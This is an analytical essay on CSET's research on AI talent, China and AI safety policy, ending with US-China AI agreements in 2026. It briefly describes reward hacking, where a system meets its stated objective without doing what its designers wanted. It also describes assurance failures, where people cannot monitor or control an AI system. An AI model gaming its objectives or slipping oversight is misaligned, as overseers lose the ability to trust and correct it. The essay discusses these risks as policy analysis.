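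*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) found that about 77% of foreigners who earned American doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in early 2017. The share was about 90% for Chinese citizens and 87% for Indians. These graduates made their choices under older visa rules and before relations with China worsened, so the figures may not hold for recent graduates.

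In *China Is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021), Zwetsloot and colleagues used enrolment figures to forecast that Chinese universities would produce more than 77,000 STEM doctorates a year by 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Without foreign students in the American total, China's lead would be more than three to one. The forecast covers all of STEM, not just AI. Degree counts also do not measure the quality of graduates, which Zwetsloot and colleagues partly addressed by noting that much of China's growth came from its better universities.

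Both findings support the easier routes to work visas and permanent residence that CSET's researchers have recommended. The United States is unlikely to match China's numbers with its own citizens, but it can recruit from the whole world, and most of the people it trains want to stay. In CSET's *Views of AI PhD Recipients on Resources*, however, people with American doctorates in AI ranked five resources for building domestic talent, and they most often put openness to foreigners last. The question was about domestic talent, so it was not a fair test of how much foreign researchers contribute.

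Others worry that foreign students and research partners will pass technology to the Chinese military, and CSET has supplied evidence for this too. Many of the civilian universities that McFaul and colleagues found among the military's suppliers have American or European partners. After a House committee reported on such ties in September 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Berkeley did the same with Tsinghua. McFaul and colleagues nevertheless opposed blanket restrictions, which could disrupt useful research and weaken American science.

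A high stay rate reduces the problem but does not remove it. Graduates who settle in the United States mostly use their skills there, although some may still share knowledge with colleagues in China. Turning students away also has a drawback, because China then keeps people who would probably have spent their careers in America.

In May 2020, the first Trump administration barred only those Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's policy of military-civil fusion. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 new graduate students a year. The paper could give only a range because the government had not published a list of the organisations covered. The estimate does not show how many of these students would have taken technology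 home, which officials would need to know to judge whether the rule is justified.

American policy towards foreign students and skilled workers has since both loosened and tightened. President Biden kept the 2020 rule, but in January 2022 his administration added 22 fields to a programme that lets foreign STEM graduates work for up to three years after their degrees. His October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to make it easier for AI experts to get visas. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In May 2025 his administration said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, and three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers.

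CSET's researchers gave supporters of skilled immigration better numbers, but there is little sign that this work changed the law. The National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny sat, recommended in 2021 that foreigners with new American STEM doctorates receive permanent residence. In 2022 the House passed a bill that would have exempted many such people from the annual limits, but Congress dropped the exemption from the final act. Biden's immigration changes fit CSET's advice, but it is hard to credit CSET with them because universities and technology companies had asked for much the same.

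### Do researchers need chips or colleagues?

CSET has also tested the assumption behind its work on chips by asking American AI researchers, in June and July 2022, what limited their work. *The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of more than 400 researchers. More of them named talent than computing power as important to the success of their projects. A later paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, based on more than 500 responses, also found more concern about talent and data than about access to computing. University and company researchers differed little on this point.

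CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* concluded that computing power is a less useful policy tool than many officials wish. Musser argued in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that policy should suit the whole field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models".

The survey is good evidence about American science policy. If most researchers need colleagues more than chips, a government that spends its whole AI budget on computers will disappoint them. The survey is much weaker evidence against export controls, because the respondents worked in a country with plenty of chips, and people seldom name something they can easily buy as their main problem. Chinese researchers who cannot buy the best chips might well answer differently. The controls also target the few very large systems that Musser called anomalous, and those systems have become far more important since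 2022. The survey does support the narrower conclusion that chip controls will do little to slow the many kinds of AI research that need only modest computing power.

### When the sources disappear

All this work depends on records that someone else can remove. Fedasiuk and colleagues put their raw contract data online so that others could check it. Such checking had become harder by 2026. The requests Probasco and colleagues studied were no longer accessible online, and the researchers left out references to individual documents, partly because the material was sensitive. Readers therefore cannot check the quotations, though they can write to the researchers with questions.

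China has also restricted access to wider collections of data. In spring 2023 the country's main academic database, CNKI, cut off foreign subscribers from some of its material, including dissertations and conference papers. Wind, a financial data company, limited what foreign customers could learn about Chinese firms. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had acted partly because of American think-tank studies, including CSET's, that used such sources. If so, CSET's published research made its later work harder. The restrictions also make trends hard to interpret, since a fall in the number of public tenders could mean that the military is buying less or just publishing less.

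In *China, Biotechnology, and BGI* (2024), Anna Puglisi and Chryssa Rask of CSET argued that Chinese state support gives companies such as BGI, a large genetics firm, an unfair advantage over foreign competitors. BGI disputed the report and threatened legal action, but Georgetown stood by the report.

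## Safety, competition and cooperation in CSET's policy arguments

CSET's work on AI safety depends much less on records that Beijing can withdraw than its research on China does. It consists mostly of conceptual arguments, past cases and testimony to Congress. Such work can show that a danger is possible and explain how it would arise, but it does not measure how likely the danger is, and there is no evidence yet on how well untried remedies work.

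### How an unreliable system becomes a security problem

CSET's researchers link safety to security. They argue that AI systems fail in unexpected ways, which is most dangerous in weapons, power grids and hospitals, and that rivalry gives states a reason to use these systems before they are ready.

In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) sorted AI failures into three types. In a robustness failure, unfamiliar input makes the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designers wanted. For example, a navigation app might send drivers down side roads that are empty because of a wildfire. In an assurance failure, people cannot properly monitor or control the system.

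In one of their invented cases, the American military builds a missile defence system called Global Eye, which can launch interceptors without human approval when its algorithms detect a missile with high confidence. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon, which the algorithms misclassify as a series of missile launches, and Global Eye fires. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors as they reach the stratosphere. Chinese commanders believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike.

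The first mistake is a robustness failure. The glare is unlike the data the system learned from, and machine learning systems can be wrong about such input with high confidence. Nobody has a chance to correct it, because the designers left people out to save seconds. On the Chinese side, the machines work, but the commanders misjudge what the radar has detected. This is close to what Danzig called an emergent effect.

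Arnold and Toner cited a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. They also cited the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Human judgment prevented disaster in the first case but not the second, so keeping a human in control helps only if that person has enough time and information to question the machine.

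Arnold and Toner put competitive pressure at the top of their list of risk factors. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX, which does not use machine learning. Boeing rushed its development to compete with an Airbus model, and two crashes killed hundreds of people. The case is good evidence that competition can make an organisation cut corners, but weaker evidence about armies. As Imbrie and Kania noted in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), armies may adopt AI slowly because of bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing.

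To reduce the risk, Arnold and Toner wanted the American government to collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as it does for aviation, and to pay for safety research and testing. They also suggested that preventing accidents could be an opportunity to engage with China, which faces the same risks.

### What rivals could do together

Imbrie and Kania had already considered what such engagement might involve, and they recognised a trade-off. If American researchers help China make its AI more reliable, a Chinese system is less likely to start a war by accident, but China may also be able to field better weapons sooner. They did not try to estimate how much each country cares about reliability before it deploys a weapon, although the effect of American help depends heavily on this. Help would make weapons safer in an army that would have deployed them anyway, but it would lead an army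 that waits for reliable systems to deploy them earlier.

CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, an op-ed version of the proposals, starts with the least sensitive steps. China, Russia and the United States would first agree on definitions of the main concepts. Unofficial experts, sometimes joined by officials, would then discuss technical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system meets its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. They would also work on common testing methods. If this went well, the three countries' armed forces could discuss testing too, and governments could share some safety technology.

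The precedent for sharing methods of testing AI is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks during the Cold War and offered to share them. A state can gain by making its enemy's weapons safer. But unlike these locks, better methods of testing AI may improve a weapon's performance as well as its safety.

Imbrie and Kania also wanted American participants in the dialogues to guard against espionage and technology transfer, and to bring up China's use of facial recognition against Uighurs. They argued that Washington needed better coordination, because no single office seemed to keep track of the dialogues.

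RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the trade-off can be partly avoided by discussing non-technical subjects, which are less likely to help Chinese developers. These include risk-management frameworks, the "red lines" at which a system's abilities should cause alarm, and how to run a government safety institute.

### Signals that cost something

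States can promise to keep humans in control of their weapons whether or not they intend to do so. In CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner addressed this problem using the idea of a costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it doesn't keep its word. Insincere states have less reason to send such signals, which makes the signals more credible. The loss can be political, reputational or financial, and the sender can incur it at different times.

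| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, after the commitment | Continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset the cost later | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

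"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 CSET paper, used Anthropic as an example from industry. It argued that Anthropic gave up an early commercial advantage by delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, which made the company's stated caution easier to believe. The paper contrasted this with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had set off a rush among competitors. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that it harmed the company. Weeks later the board dismissed him, but he soon returned and she left the board.

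CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that some signals are unintentional and that others confuse their audience. Chip controls could confuse Beijing. They cost American companies sales, so Beijing has reason to take them seriously, but it may see them as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy when Washington means only to limit China's weapons.

### The incident channel of 2026

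Washington and Beijing have since taken some of the steps that Imbrie and Kania proposed, though no public evidence shows that CSET's papers influenced them. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

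Imbrie and Kania wanted to begin with shared definitions, but the US and Chinese governments still use different names for the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while China's State Council calls it AI.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what Imbrie and Kania had in mind. The incident channel is less clearly defined. Officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

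These details would determine whether the channel is useful in an emergency. In the Global Eye case, the Chinese commanders would have to receive and believe an American warning before they ordered a strike. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments therefore need a habit of talking.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to major operations, which would exclude many decisions. The reported terms include no way to check compliance. This is a weak signal by the standard of *Decoding Intentions*, because a government risks little by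 breaking a promise if the other side cannot find out.

### Would regulation hand China the lead?

Even if the United States reaches agreements with China, it must still decide what to require of its own companies. In May 2023 Altman warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry enough for China or another country to get ahead. Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding responded to this concern in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023).

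Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on American research and technology, and that Chinese developers faced much tighter political, regulatory and economic limits. They therefore concluded that China was not in a position to surge ahead even if new rules slowed American innovation, which they doubted would happen. That September, Ding (2023) told senators in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China was also weak at spreading new technology through its economy, an ability he considered crucial to assessing a country's technological strength.

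The first premise has weakened the most. China is now only three or four months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if a rule delayed American releases by six months. The second premise still holds in part. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to a later article in *Foreign Affairs*, and Chinese developers still use American chips and models.

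Chinese developers have since come within months of the best American models, despite the tighter limits that Toner, Xiao and Ding described. This undermines the idea that those limits would keep China far behind, but it supports the three writers' doubt that regulation slows innovation much. Their argument still works for rules that take companies little time, such as a duty to report test results, but a long licensing process would now need a separate defence.

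### What Toner told the Senate

On 22 April 2026, Toner recommended the lighter kind of rules at a Senate hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. Much of her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) was about distillation, in which developers use a stronger model's output to improve a weaker one. American companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts.

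Toner accepted that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but she thought it unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. Distillation can produce training data, but copying a whole model requires its weights, the numbers that training produces, which fill a file of several terabytes. Other valuable information can also be stolen. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee who had taken confidential files, many of them about AI chips. Toner also told the senators that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative", so it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that theft alone explains their progress.

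She therefore advised against measures aimed only at distillation, because they could block legitimate customers or draw resources away from worse threats. She wanted the Justice Department to make clear that companies may cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. She also wanted companies to have more freedom to vet and monitor staff with access to secrets, but without broad measures against immigrants, on whom American AI depends.

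Toner then warned senators against letting companies use trade secrecy as an excuse to hide risks. She wanted companies to disclose their test results, the goals they train models to pursue, why they think their precautions are adequate, and their progress in automating AI research. She also wanted Congress to protect employees who report dangers. She said it was unprecedented for government to be so little involved in developing such a strategically important technology, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026).

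Toner argued that secrecy towards China is compatible with disclosure at home because they mostly concern different information. A company can keep its training methods secret and still report what its models can do. The distinction is less clear for automated research, because a company that reveals which research tasks its AI can perform also gives competitors an idea of what to try. Part of Toner's solution was to send sensitive information only to the government, or to an auditor who works inside the company.

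For more on automated research, Toner referred the senators to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a CSET workshop report on which she was lead author. The worry is that AI that speeds up AI research will produce better AI, which will speed up research again, in a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. The workshop participants disagreed about how far this would go, and their assumptions differed so much that new data may not settle the matter. The case for disclosure holds whoever is right, because a government would want to know early whether such a loop had begun.

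### Do the positions fit together?

CSET has no single doctrine on safety and competition. *AI Accidents* includes a note that its authors alone are responsible for its views, and Ding was outside CSET when he wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article with Toner. McFaul and Bresnick, who argued for tighter chip controls in 2026, did not write the papers on accidents and signals. Toner's views carry more institutional weight now that she runs CSET, and they are fairly consistent. She regards competitive pressure as dangerous, denies that it rules out regulation, and wants companies to guard their technology but disclose its risks. Her caution is harder to reconcile with some of her colleagues' advice on chips.

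One argument is that a lead over China gives American companies time for safety work. If China is well behind, a company can delay a model for further testing without fear that a Chinese competitor will overtake it, and chip controls help to keep China behind. But this only improves safety if companies use the time, and Toner's recommendations to the Senate included no rule for when a company should slow down. A lead of three or four months also does not allow for much delay. If AI begins to automate AI research, a small lead may grow quickly, which would make companies less willing to give any of it up.

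A second defence is that narrow controls leave room for talks. Khan's plan was narrow, since it allowed civilian chip sales. Washington's controls are much broader, but even these have not prevented talks. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Trump and Xi still met three days later and, according to Bessent, agreed on human involvement in military decisions. But the agreement required little of either side, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the détente.

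The objection to both defences is that controls intensify the rivalry that makes caution harder. Arnold and Toner's list of risk factors and Trump's own reasoning both support this objection. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both men used what critics call a competition framing, which treats AI policy chiefly as a contest to stay ahead of China.

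But the rivalry is older than the October 2022 rules, and a weaker competitor also puts less pressure on the leader. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. CSET's researchers can recommend chip controls, disclosure at home and talks with China without contradicting themselves, provided that governments adopt all three. So far Washington has gone much further with the controls than with the other two. The United States still had no federal regulatory framework for AI when Toner testified, and the talks with China had barely begun. An adviser cannot make officials accept a whole package, but can expect a government bent on competition to choose the parts that suit it.

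### Criticism from two directions

Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, made a more political version of the objection. In articles from 2023 and 2024, it charged that funders worried about AI risk had helped to stoke a cold war with China. This is unconvincing as an account of Open Philanthropy's intentions, because Open Philanthropy warned about superiority when it founded CSET. Washington was also already pressing the Dutch over EUV machines in CSET's first year. But neither point shows that the funding had no such effect, since CSET probably did sharpen the later equipment controls.

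In October 2023 Politico accused much the same network of nearly the opposite. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network pushed remote catastrophes onto the agenda and drew attention away from present harms such as bias. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks. Both charges could be partly true, because a foundation that supports many organisations can strengthen both advocates of competition and people worried about catastrophe, in different offices.

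CSET's work only partly fits Politico's charge. Arnold and Toner listed wrongful arrests based on facial recognition among the accidents that had already happened, along with a racially biased algorithm that many hospitals used to identify high-risk patients. Toner's Senate testimony gave far more attention to superintelligence and loss of human control. But published test results and whistleblower protections would also help officials deal with the harms that Politico's critics had in mind.
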